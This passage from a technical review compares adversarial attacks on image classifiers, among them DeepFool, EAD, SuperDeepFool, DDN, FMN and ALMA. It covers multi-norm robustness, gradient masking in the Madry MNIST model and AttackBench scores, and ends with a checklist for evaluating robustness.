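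Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that resistance to changes measured in one norm can conflict with resistance to changes measured in another. In their artificial task, each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, which usually equals the class, and many weak features, which are mostly noise but correlate slightly with the class. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1. For class +1, their sum has an average of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time.

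A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands every ℓ∞ change below 1, but an ℓ1 change just above 1 fools it. A classifier that adds up the weak features typically withstands ℓ1 changes of up to about 300, but an ℓ∞ change of 0.06 to every feature shifts the average sum from 300 to −300.

No classifier can resist both attacks on these data. Suppose one attacker lowers all the weak features of a class +1 example by 0.06, and another flips the strong feature of a class −1 example. Both examples then have a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. The classifier cannot tell them apart, although their correct answers differ. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, which is no better than giving the same answer every time. Tramèr and Boneh note that their data are much simpler than real images, so the proof does not show that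 image classifiers must have the same limitation.

### DeepFool as teacher and judge

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried a simpler form of adversarial training in 2015. They made DeepFool examples from the training images, then trained four small networks on only those examples for five extra epochs (passes through the data) at half the usual learning rate. Each network saw the same examples in all five epochs, whereas Madry and colleagues' method makes new ones as the network changes.

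DeepFool's average distance rose by 50% on the MNIST networks. It rose by about 40% on Network in Network, the larger CIFAR-10 network, which takes the relative distance from 0.023 to about 0.032. Test error fell slightly on all four networks, for example from 1% to 0.8% on the MNIST LeNet.

Training that network on fast gradient sign examples instead of DeepFool's raised its error to 4.4%, and this training made some networks less robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the perturbations were too large, and tested this by training networks on DeepFool perturbations doubled and tripled in size. The larger perturbations produced less robust networks. Some of these perturbations may have changed one digit into another, in which case the network was learning from wrong labels.

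The gains of 40% and 50% are weak evidence because DeepFool both made the training examples and measured the result. DeepFool gives only an upper bound on the true distance, so the distance it reports can grow because the boundary has moved away or because DeepFool has become worse at finding it. Training can make DeepFool worse at this. *Decoupling Direction and Norm* describes earlier work in which networks were trained on their own one-step examples. The networks learned gradients that produced easy examples, which then had little effect on the training.

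DeepFool's error also varies enough between networks to produce a gain of this size. In the max-pooling test by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, DeepFool's distance more than doubled, while SuperDeepFool's rose by about 30%. Their results for three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks show that DeepFool can rank networks wrongly. The last column gives the smallest average distance from six attacks, including versions with a line search.

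| Network | DeepFool, ℓ2 | SuperDeepFool, ℓ2 | Smallest of six attacks, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Robust network 1 | 1.02 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Robust network 2 | 1.73 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Robust network 3 | 1.36 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

Network 2 appears 27% more robust than network 3 when measured with DeepFool, but network 3 is 14% more robust by the smallest distances. All three networks are still far more robust than the ordinary one, so DeepFool can detect a large effect of training, but it is much less reliable for an effect of 40%. Measuring the retrained networks with the slower method of Szegedy and colleagues would have provided a check on DeepFool's results, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not report doing this.

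### Retraining on EAD examples

Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on MNIST with two attacks, so that they could test a network trained on one attack's examples against the other attack. They took 1,000 training images and used each attack to push every image towards each of the nine wrong classes, which gave 9,000 examples per attack. They added these examples, with the correct labels, to the original training set and retrained the network.

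Both attacks still succeeded on every test image with a random target, but they needed more distortion.

| Examples added to the training set | EAD with ℓ1 rule, ℓ1 | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.11 | 1.972 |
| EAD | 17.04 | 2.468 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 15.49 | 2.470 |
| Both | 16.83 | 2.513 |

Training on EAD examples raised the ℓ1 distance needed to fool the model by 21%, compared with 10% for Carlini-Wagner examples. Against the ℓ2 attack, both sets gave a 25% gain. Training on ℓ1 examples therefore seems to help in both norms, while training on ℓ2 examples helps less against ℓ1 attacks.

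Chen and colleagues conclude that ℓ1 examples complement adversarial training, but using both sets added little. It raised the ℓ2 distance by less than 2% over either set alone, and the ℓ1 distance was slightly smaller than with EAD examples alone. Differences this small could come from chance in training, and the combined set was also twice as large. As in the DeepFool experiment, the examples came from the old network and stayed fixed, which makes this a much milder form of adversarial training than Madry and colleagues' method.

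### EAD against the Madry MNIST model

Madry and colleagues released their MNIST model with a public challenge to attack it by changing each pixel by at most 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit and attacked the model with EAD.

They used a transfer attack on the Madry model. They trained three undefended networks with the same architecture, made examples that fooled all three, and tested these on the Madry model. Because the attack relied on transfer, they tried several values of κ. They used 1,000 test images and set β to 0.01, the largest value they tried. For the two gradient attacks, they tested ε from 0.1 to 1.0 and reported the smallest value that gave the highest success rate. The iterated gradient attack is projected gradient descent without the random start.

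| Attack | Targeted success | ℓ1 / ℓ2 / ℓ∞ | Untargeted success | ℓ1 / ℓ2 / ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 68.5% | 188.3 / 8.95 / 0.60 | 99.9% | 270.5 / 13.27 / 0.80 |
| Iterated gradient | 75.1% | 144.5 / 7.41 / 0.92 | 99.8% | 199.4 / 10.66 / 0.90 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 92.9% | 117.5 / 8.04 / 0.99 | 99.1% | 78.7 / 5.60 / 0.94 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 27.4% | 25.8 / 3.21 / 0.88 | 39.9% | 19.2 / 2.64 / 0.80 |
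| EAD, κ = 30 | 85.8% | 49.6 / 5.18 / 1.00 | 94.5% | 34.3 / 4.19 / 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 98.5% | 93.5 / 7.71 / 1.00 | 99.6% | 57.7 / 5.84 / 1.00 |

At κ = 50, EAD succeeds nearly as often as projected gradient descent in the untargeted test, with 79% less ℓ1 distortion and 56% less ℓ2 distortion. In the targeted test, EAD succeeds far more often. Projected gradient descent is a weak baseline for ℓ1 and ℓ2 distortion because it uses all the ℓ∞ distortion it is allowed and does not minimize the other two.

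The Carlini-Wagner attack is a fairer comparison for EAD. At κ = 30, its untargeted success rate is 71.3% with an ℓ2 distortion of 3.70. Interpolating between EAD's results gives about 77% at the same ℓ2 distortion. The gap is wider at equal ℓ1 distortion, where EAD succeeds roughly 98% of the time and Carlini-Wagner 71%.

Sharma and Chen's tests of β also help explain why EAD transfers better. With β = 0.0001, which makes the ℓ1 penalty small, EAD's targeted success rate is close to that of the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 10 and κ = 30. At κ = 70, it is 74.3%, compared with 34.8% for Carlini-Wagner. Most of EAD's lead at high κ therefore seems to come from its solver, as the results on distilled networks suggested. The ℓ1 penalty matters at low κ. At κ = 10, raising β to 0.01 increases EAD's targeted success rate from 1.4% to 27.4%.

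EAD's targeted success at κ = 50 also depended on the number of source networks, falling from 98.5% with three to 67.2% with one.

Sharma and Chen claim that EAD's examples show minimal visual distortion. They illustrate this with untargeted examples at κ = 10, next to examples from projected gradient descent at ε = 0.8. At these settings, EAD fooled the model on 39.9% of images and projected gradient descent on 99.9%. The pictures therefore do not show what EAD's examples look like when the attack nearly always succeeds. At κ = 50, EAD's examples have an ℓ1 size of 57.7, equivalent to turning about 58 of the 784 pixels from black to white.

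### What the model had promised

The obvious objection is that Madry and colleagues claimed resistance only to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, meaning that no pixel changes by more than 0.3. EAD's successful examples far exceed this limit, as their largest pixel change averages 0.8 or more. Tramèr and Boneh call it somewhat unfair to say the model overfits when it does exactly what it was trained to do.

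Sharma and Chen reply that the limit constrains attackers unrealistically, and that ℓ∞ alone is a poor measure of visible change. They also tested whether training with a larger limit would solve the problem. At ε = 0.3, their retrained model classified 98.16% of ordinary digits and 91.14% of attacked ones correctly. At ε = 0.4, both figures fell to 11.35%, and they stayed between 10% and 12% for every larger limit. The digit 1 makes up 11.35% of the MNIST test set, so the network trained at ε = 0.4 probably classified every image as a 1.

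This reply is only partly convincing. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could succeed at 0.5 or above. Only the failure at 0.4 is evidence about the training method, and another method might do better there. The result does support the narrower point that raising the ℓ∞ limit does not make a classifier resistant to large changes in a few pixels. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) examines how far ℓ1 attacks depend on such changes.

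Sharma and Chen's experiment does not refute the robustness claimed for the model. It also cannot show how close the model's decision boundary is to the original images, because transferred examples change the images much more than is needed to fool the model.

### Hidden gradients on MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh trained a network against projected gradient descent, with the same architecture and the same ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. They attacked it directly, counting only perturbations within fixed limits, and compared gradient attacks with attacks that use only the predicted class.

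Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1 gradient attack, SLIDE, raises or lowers the pixels with the largest gradient entries by equal amounts and then brings the total change back within the limit. The Pointwise Attack (ℓ1) and the Boundary Attack (ℓ2) need no gradients. In the last column, an image counts as correctly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under every attack that Tramèr and Boneh ran in that norm.

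| Network and limit | Accuracy under gradient attack | Accuracy under gradient-free attack | Accuracy under all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, ℓ1 ≤ 10 | 13.0% (SLIDE) | 72.1% (Pointwise) | 12.4% |
| ℓ∞-trained, ℓ1 ≤ 10 | 66.9% (SLIDE) | 15.0% (Pointwise) | 12.1% |
| Undefended, ℓ2 ≤ 2 | 10.4% (Carlini-Wagner) | 31.0% (Boundary) | 8.5% |
| ℓ∞-trained, ℓ2 ≤ 2 | 78.4% (Carlini-Wagner) | 14.0% (Boundary) | 11.3% |

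Gradient-free attacks show that ℓ∞ training gives almost no resistance in the other two norms, although it appears to give strong resistance when tested only with gradient attacks. An ℓ1 change of 10 or less is enough to get most digits misclassified, whereas Sharma and Chen's transferred examples needed 57.7 for near-certain success.

Tramèr and Boneh found the cause in the network's first layer. Most of its filters have very small weights, but three act as thresholds. In the model that Madry and colleagues trained, one of them is approximately

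z = ReLU(1.34·(x − 0.3))

where x is a pixel value and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If an attacker brightens a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, z stays at zero. If the pixel goes all the way to 1, z jumps to 0.94 and overrides the signal from the weak filters. At the starting point, however, the gradient of z is zero, so nothing tells a gradient attack that this pixel is worth changing.

The thresholds are a real defence under the ℓ∞ limit because most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so changes of up to 0.3 rarely switch a threshold filter on or off. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can change a few pixels by much more than 0.3, but it can't use the gradient to find them.

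DeepFool and EAD have the same weakness and can report distances that are far too large on such a network. DeepFool spreads each step in proportion to the gradient difference, so it hardly changes the black background. EAD can reset the remaining small changes to zero. The Carlini-Wagner result is a particular reason for caution with EAD, which uses the same loss. Sharma and Chen avoided the problem because their examples came from networks without this training.

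An evaluator can check for hidden gradients by running a gradient-free attack on a sample of images. If that attack finds smaller perturbations than DeepFool or EAD, the gradient-based distances are not trustworthy.

### Training against several norms

Training directly on ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks appears to give real resistance. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1-trained MNIST network kept 78.5% accuracy under all attacks with ℓ1 ≤ 10, and their ℓ2-trained network kept 71.8% under all attacks with ℓ2 ≤ 2. But at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the two networks' accuracies were 0% and 0.4%, respectively.

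Tramèr and Boneh then trained a network on all three norms, using the strongest of the three attacks on each image. The network again learned thresholds and masked its gradients against the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Accuracy was 52.4% when the attacker could choose any of the norms. With ℓ1 ≤ 10, accuracy was 70% under EAD alone and 62.6% under all the ℓ1 attacks together.

On CIFAR-10 they trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 and ℓ1 changes of up to 2,000/255, or about 7.84.

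| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ ≤ 4/255 | EAD, ℓ1 ≤ 7.84 | Pointwise, ℓ1 ≤ 7.84 | Either norm, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0% | 0% | 29.6% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 17.6% | 52.7% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.6% | 84.7% | 53.1% |
| Both, strongest attack | 91.2% | 65.7% | 63.0% | 83.4% | 61.1% |

EAD beats the gradient-free attack on all four networks, so these results show no sign of the MNIST problem. SLIDE's results are within two percentage points of EAD's, which is further reason to trust them. EAD's success rates at this limit also differ clearly between the networks, whereas without a limit they would probably all be close to 100%.

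The ℓ1-trained network resists ℓ∞ attacks better than the ℓ∞-trained network resists EAD, keeping 53.4% accuracy compared with 17.6%. Training on both norms gives the best protection against an attacker who can choose either norm, although accuracy under each is 3 to 5 percentage points lower than with training on that norm alone. An attacker who splits the allowance between the two norms lowers accuracy slightly further, from 61.1% to 58%.

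These accuracies are upper bounds, since a stronger attack could lower them. Tramèr and Boneh's paper lists 20 random restarts for its CIFAR-10 gradient attacks and 40 for MNIST, although *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says they mention none and suggests that restarts might lower the accuracies.

To calculate accuracy at an ℓ1 limit from EAD's results, an evaluator should set κ to 0 and use the ℓ1 rule, because the EN rule can keep an image that exceeds the limit and discard a successful one within it.

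### Training on SuperDeepFool examples

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the 2015 DeepFool one, but with a better attack and several evaluation methods. They trained a WRN-28-10 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, then on SuperDeepFool examples for 60 more. They limited the attack to six iterations and an ℓ2 size of 2.6. They compared the resulting network with a public one trained on examples from DDN, the ℓ2 attack introduced in *Decoupling Direction and Norm*.

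SuperDeepFool, DDN, FAB and ALMA found median distances between 1.01 and 1.06 on the new network and between 0.71 and 0.75 on the older one. The smallest median is 42% larger for the new network. Three of these attacks played no part in training it, so their similar results are much better evidence than using DeepFool to test a network trained with DeepFool. A fifth attack, FMN, found a median of 1.43 on both networks, so a test with FMN alone would not have shown the difference.

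They also ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that measures accuracy at a fixed limit, on 1,000 images per limit.

| Limit | Trained on SuperDeepFool examples | Trained on DDN examples |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.8% | 89.1% |
| ℓ2 ≤ 0.3 | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| ℓ2 ≤ 0.4 | 79.7% | 73.0% |
| ℓ2 ≤ 0.5 | 68.1% | 67.5% |
| ℓ2 ≤ 0.6 | 63.9% | 61.7% |
| ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255 | 38.1% | 29.6% |

The new network is 6.7 points more accurate at an ℓ2 limit of 0.4 but only 0.6 points more accurate at 0.5. With 1,000 images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference at 0.5 could be chance. Because the difference changes this much between the two limits, accuracy is worth measuring at several.

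The new network's score also curves less. The score's average second derivative, relative to the length of the gradient, is 1.7, compared with 4.3 for the DDN-trained network and 74 for an ordinary one. DeepFool's linear approximation should therefore be more accurate on such networks. The ratio of DeepFool's distance to SuperDeepFool's was lower on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one, but it was higher on the robust MNIST network than on either ResNet-50.

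SuperDeepFool can also help measure accuracy under a fixed limit on perturbation size. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced AutoAttack's slowest component with it and tested six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. At ℓ2 ≤ 0.5, the models' accuracy ranged from 62.2% to 82.1%, while an ordinary network scored 0%. Accuracy under the modified AutoAttack was within 1.2 points of accuracy under the original on four models and about 4 points lower on the other two. The modified version used 23% to 65% fewer gradients than the original.

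## Checking a result against stronger attacks

DeepFool and EAD give only upper bounds on the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, so the practical check is to run other attacks on the same images. If any of them finds a smaller perturbation, the original distance was too large by at least the difference. If none does, the original distance is more credible but still unproven.

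### How AttackBench scores an attack

Cinà and colleagues turned this check into a benchmark, AttackBench. They collected 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, from six libraries and from the original code. They ran these untargeted on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks.

Once an attack has used its 2,000 passes on an image, AttackBench returns the correct class and a zero gradient, so the attack can finish without crashing but cannot improve.

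For each image, the reference is the smallest distance that any of the attacks found. The score compares areas under robustness curves. Let ε₀ be the distortion at which the reference curve reaches zero, ρ the accuracy without an attack, S the area under the tested attack's curve up to ε₀, and S* the area under the reference curve. The optimality score is

(ρ·ε₀ − S) / (ρ·ε₀ − S*)

An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ has an area of ρ·ε₀ and scores 0. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1, or 100%. An attack's overall score is its average score over the networks.

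Suppose two attacks, P and Q, find these distances for four correctly classified images:

| Image | P | Q | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Here ρ is 1 and ε₀ is 1.0. The area under a curve up to ε₀ is the average distance, with distances above 1.0 counted as 1.0. The areas are 0.55 for the reference, 0.65 for P and 0.575 for Q. P therefore scores (1 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.55), or 78%, and Q scores (1 − 0.575)/(1 − 0.55), or 94%.

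The hardest image can distort the score. P would still score 78% if it had failed on image 4 altogether. If the reference distance for image 4 were 5 instead of 1, and P needed more than 5, its score would rise to 97%, even though its distances for images 2 and 3 would still be 25% and 50% too large. A score near 100% therefore does not guarantee that typical distances are close to the smallest known ones. Evaluators can avoid this problem by dividing each distance by the smallest known distance for the same image and reporting the median ratio.

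### Four newer attacks

DDN, an ℓ2 attack, controls the direction and length of the perturbation separately. Each step moves along the gradient and then rescales the whole perturbation to a set length. If the result fools the network, DDN slightly reduces the length for the next step. Otherwise, it slightly increases it. In the earlier example that starts inside the circle, the true distance is 1 and DeepFool returns 1.53. If DDN started with a length of 1.5 and changed it by 5% each time, it would drop just below 1 after eight reductions, fail to fool the network, and then succeed again at 1.045.

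FMN works on a similar principle but supports the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Until its first success, it estimates the distance to the boundary from the loss and the gradient, much as DeepFool does. It then sets its limit just below the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far and raises the limit when it fails. These adjustments get smaller during the run.

ALMA, which has ℓ1 and ℓ2 versions, minimises an objective like EAD's. It adjusts the weight on misclassification for each image during a single run, so it needs no outer search for c.

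ℓ1-APGD is a fixed-budget attack. Each step changes only the pixels with the largest gradient entries, and the attack adapts both the number of pixels and the step size. It then moves to the nearest image that satisfies the ℓ1 limit and the pixel range together. To get a minimum distance from it, Cinà and colleagues ran it at ten limits for each image. They started at an ℓ1 size of 10, doubled the limit after a failure or halved it after a success, and then narrowed the interval between the two.

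### DeepFool's scores

The table gives ℓ2 scores in percent on the five CIFAR-10 networks. For the newer attacks, it uses the best-scoring implementation on each network.

| Network | DeepFool, original | DeepFool, Foolbox | DeepFool, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | DDN | ALMA | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.2 | 67.2 | 47.9 | 98.0 | 98.9 | 97.6 |
| Certified defence | 58.0 | 57.6 | 44.9 | 88.7 | 82.8 | 85.2 |
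| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 27.1 | 27.1 | 19.8 | 98.0 | 62.5 | 93.9 |
| Hidden gradients | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 83.2 | 37.6 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.1 | 96.6 | 98.4 | 96.4 |

DeepFool's best version ranked between 27th and 40th of the 42 ℓ2 implementations, depending on the network. The Toolbox version ranked between 34th and last. DeepFool has no ImageNet scores because Cinà and colleagues dropped some implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10.

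The network with hidden gradients is the clearest example of why a result needs checking. Foolbox's DeepFool fooled it on every image but scored 0.9%, so nearly all of its perturbations were larger than the one the reference needed for the hardest image. A misleading gradient can make DeepFool's step very large. Two of the three versions of FAB, which also uses a linear approximation of the boundary, scored only 1.2% to 1.4%.

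DeepFool's low scores partly reflect how little computation it uses. On the undefended network, its original code made an average of 4 forward and 24 backward passes per image, while DDN used all 2,000 allowed. The benchmark shows that a longer search can do much better than DeepFool, which stops early, but it does not test whether DDN would still win with only 28 passes.

Some of the published scores conflict with the formula. Torchattacks' version of APGD made one forward pass per image on the undefended network and no backward passes. Its 5.2% success rate probably counts only images that the network already got wrong. The formula should therefore give it a score of about zero, but the table lists 66.2%, almost the same as DeepFool. Scores for implementations with low success rates are therefore unreliable. The comparison of Foolbox's DeepFool with DDN is more reliable, because both fooled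 the undefended network on every image. It also agrees with the earlier SuperDeepFool tests, where ALMA clearly beat DeepFool on a network of the same design.

### EAD's scores

EAD did better in its own norm. These are the ℓ1 scores on the same networks, again in percent.

| Network | EAD, Foolbox | EAD, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | FMN | ALMA | ℓ1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82 | 73 | 97 | 97 | 96 |
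| Certified defence | 61 | 41 | 75 | 55 | 83 |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 48 | 57 | 94 | 87 | 89 |
| Hidden gradients | 83 | 38 | 91 | 17 | 91 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 86 | 58 | 95 | 96 | 97 |

Foolbox's EAD ranked between 9th and 18th of 21 implementations, and the Toolbox's between 13th and 19th. If we count only the best version of each attack, EAD comes fifth on both datasets. On ImageNet it scored 90.7%, compared with 98% for APGD, and took less than a quarter of the time of any other attack in the top five.

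The default settings probably held EAD back. The results for individual networks show that Foolbox's version used only about 440 to 730 of its 2,000 passes, though the summary table gives a much higher count. It could have used the rest for more iterations or other values of β. FMN and ℓ1-APGD beat EAD on every network, but these short runs don't show how they would compare with EAD's full search.

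ALMA's results show why one strong attack is not enough. ALMA tied for first place on the undefended network, but on the network with hidden gradients it scored 17%, while Foolbox's EAD scored 83%. An evaluator who had replaced EAD with ALMA would have overestimated that network's robustness. PDPGD was the top ℓ1 attack on CIFAR-10 overall, with 93.2%. It uses proximal steps, as EAD does, so EAD's basic approach to the ℓ1 penalty remains competitive.

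### The same attack in different libraries

Two implementations of the same attack can differ in success rate as much as two different attacks. On the undefended network, the Toolbox's DeepFool used the full 2,000 passes but succeeded on only 78.1% of images. The original code succeeded on 96.3% with 28 passes, so the Toolbox's low score is probably due to a fault or an unsuitable default rather than a limit of the method.

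Newer attacks can have the same problem. On the undefended network, Foolbox's ℓ2 version of FMN scored 66.2%, below DeepFool, while the original code scored 97.6%. Foolbox's ℓ1 version matched the original.

Cinà and colleagues traced some of the differences to specific settings. Under ℓ1, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the Toolbox's version scored about 26%. The Toolbox's version starts from five random points instead of one, which uses up the passes before the attack can try smaller limits. The original code is not always the best choice, however. On ImageNet under ℓ2, it scored only 36.2%, while the version in Adversarial Library, which has a different default loss, scored 95.9%.

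Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, also found several errors that make attacks crash. Torchattacks' DeepFool stops with an indexing error if a batch contains a label equal to the number of classes, and Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN has a similar fault. A wrong default is harder to notice than a crash, because the attack can still return plausible distances that are far too large. They advise users to audit an implementation before relying on it, and they maintain an online ranking that is open to new attacks.

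Rounding may explain why Adversarial Library's standard DDN scored 93.3% on the undefended network and 82.4% on the one trained for unseen attacks, while a variant called DDN-NQ scored 98% on both. NQ probably stands for "no quantisation", meaning that the attack does not round pixels to the 256 levels of an image file. If so, comparing rounded with unrounded distances unfairly favours the unrounded ones, especially when the perturbations are small.

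### Combining attacks

Different attacks find the smallest change on different images, so evaluators usually run several and keep the smallest distance found for each image. Scionis and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of queries among a group of attacks. Their group contained seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, ALMA, FMN and a version of APGD that they adapted to search for the smallest distance in a single run. They also allowed random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes.

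Their algorithm starts with no attacks. At each step, it adds a new attack run or extends an existing one, choosing whichever option raises the average optimality score most per additional query. They chose the combinations on 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each network. For comparison, they ran AutoAttack, which includes FAB.

| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% |
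| Average score, 12,000-query combination | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| Networks where the combination's score matched or beat AutoAttack's | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Networks where it matched or beat AutoAttack at the usual distortion limit | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

The only ℓ2 exception on the whole-curve score was a difference of 0.04 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favours the combinations, because the reference distances came from the same pool of attacks. AutoAttack also gives no distance for each image, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten limits and drew straight lines between the results. The last row of the table, which compares accuracy at the usual ℓ2 limit, avoids both problems. There, the combination lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack. On one ImageNet network, the combination reduced accuracy to 15.5%, while AutoAttack reduced it to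 20.3%.

The pool contains neither DeepFool nor EAD, yet it gives strong results on these robust networks, which fits the two attacks' AttackBench scores. They might still improve the results, but nobody ran them in this comparison. An attack that does poorly on average can still find the smallest perturbation for a few images, and adding its results can only lower the combined distances or leave them unchanged. Adding DeepFool would take little extra computation, since a typical run needs well under 1% of 12,000 queries. The comparison also does not measure performance on undefended networks, and because every attack in the pool uses gradients, the combinations can fail on networks that hide their gradients.

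Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save queries when comparing a new network with an established one. If a 4,000-query test already puts the new network's curve below the established network's 12,000-query curve, they would reject the new network, because more queries can only lower its curve further. This doesn't prove that the new network is less robust, because the established network's curve is also an upper bound on its true robustness, and a better attack might lower it below the new network's.

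### How concentrated an ℓ1 attack needs to be

The same ℓ1 distance can describe a few large pixel changes or thousands of tiny ones. EAD tends to produce a few large changes. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* examines whether ℓ1 attacks need such large changes to succeed. It tests ℓ1-APGD, FMN and SLIDE with limits on both the total ℓ1 change and the change to any single pixel value.

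Testing the three attacks on six ordinarily trained networks gave 18 cases. In every case, the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's successes was 32/255 or lower, and in some it was as low as 2/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their successes, the largest change fell by about 80%, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. For ℓ1-APGD on an ImageNet ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate only from 89% to 85%.

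Each cap was chosen to keep at least 95%, so the 97% figure is less informative than how tight the caps could be. On the ResNet-50, the median effective number of changed values was 1,770 for capped ℓ1-APGD perturbations and 215 for uncapped ones of equal ℓ1 size, so smaller use of the ℓ1 allowance does not explain why the capped perturbations were more spread out.

The results on adversarially trained networks varied much more. For ℓ1-APGD, a network trained against ℓ1 attacks allowed a cap of 32/255, while two networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks allowed no cap. This makes sense because ℓ∞ training teaches a network to resist small changes to many pixels. For SLIDE, one of these ℓ∞-trained networks did allow a cap of 4/255. But without a cap, SLIDE had succeeded on only 6% of that network's images, compared with 21% for ℓ1-APGD, so it had to fool the network on only a few images to keep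 95% of its success.

A standard attack can miss perturbations that would fool the classifier. On a vision transformer, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, even though the uncapped test allowed every capped perturbation. On the ResNet-50, running the attack five times instead of once reduced a similar gap from 4 percentage points to 2. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with an ℓ1 limit of 4, AutoAttack succeeded on 98.5% of 1,000 images, compared with 96.2% for ℓ1-APGD and 95.7% for FMN.

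The study did not test EAD, so it does not show whether EAD's perturbations could be spread out as easily. Capping how much EAD can change each pixel would be simple, because the user could narrow the range allowed in its thresholding step to values within the cap of the original pixel. Until someone tests EAD with a cap, an EAD result should include the largest pixel change as well as the ℓ1 distance.

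The study also compared two ways of limiting every change to 16/255 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18: applying the cap throughout the search, or clipping the finished perturbation. FMN's success rate was about 92% with the cap but only 3.8% with clipping. For ℓ1-APGD, the rates were 92% and 47%. Clipping probably lowers FMN's rate more because FMN, like DeepFool and EAD, looks for images just past the boundary.

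### A short checklist

1. **Classify the final image again.** Clip the pixels to the valid range, round them to 256 levels if the image has to work as a file, and only then check the class and measure the distance.
2. **State the norm and the scale.** Say whether pixels run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, and whether the distance is absolute or relative to the image. Give the library, its version and every setting.
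3. **Report the whole robustness curve.** Include the accuracy without an attack, and say how the averages treat images that the network already misclassified.
4. **Run a second attack on the same images and keep the smaller distance for each.** DDN or FMN is a good check on DeepFool, and ℓ1-APGD or FMN on EAD. If the network may hide its gradients, add an attack that does not use them.
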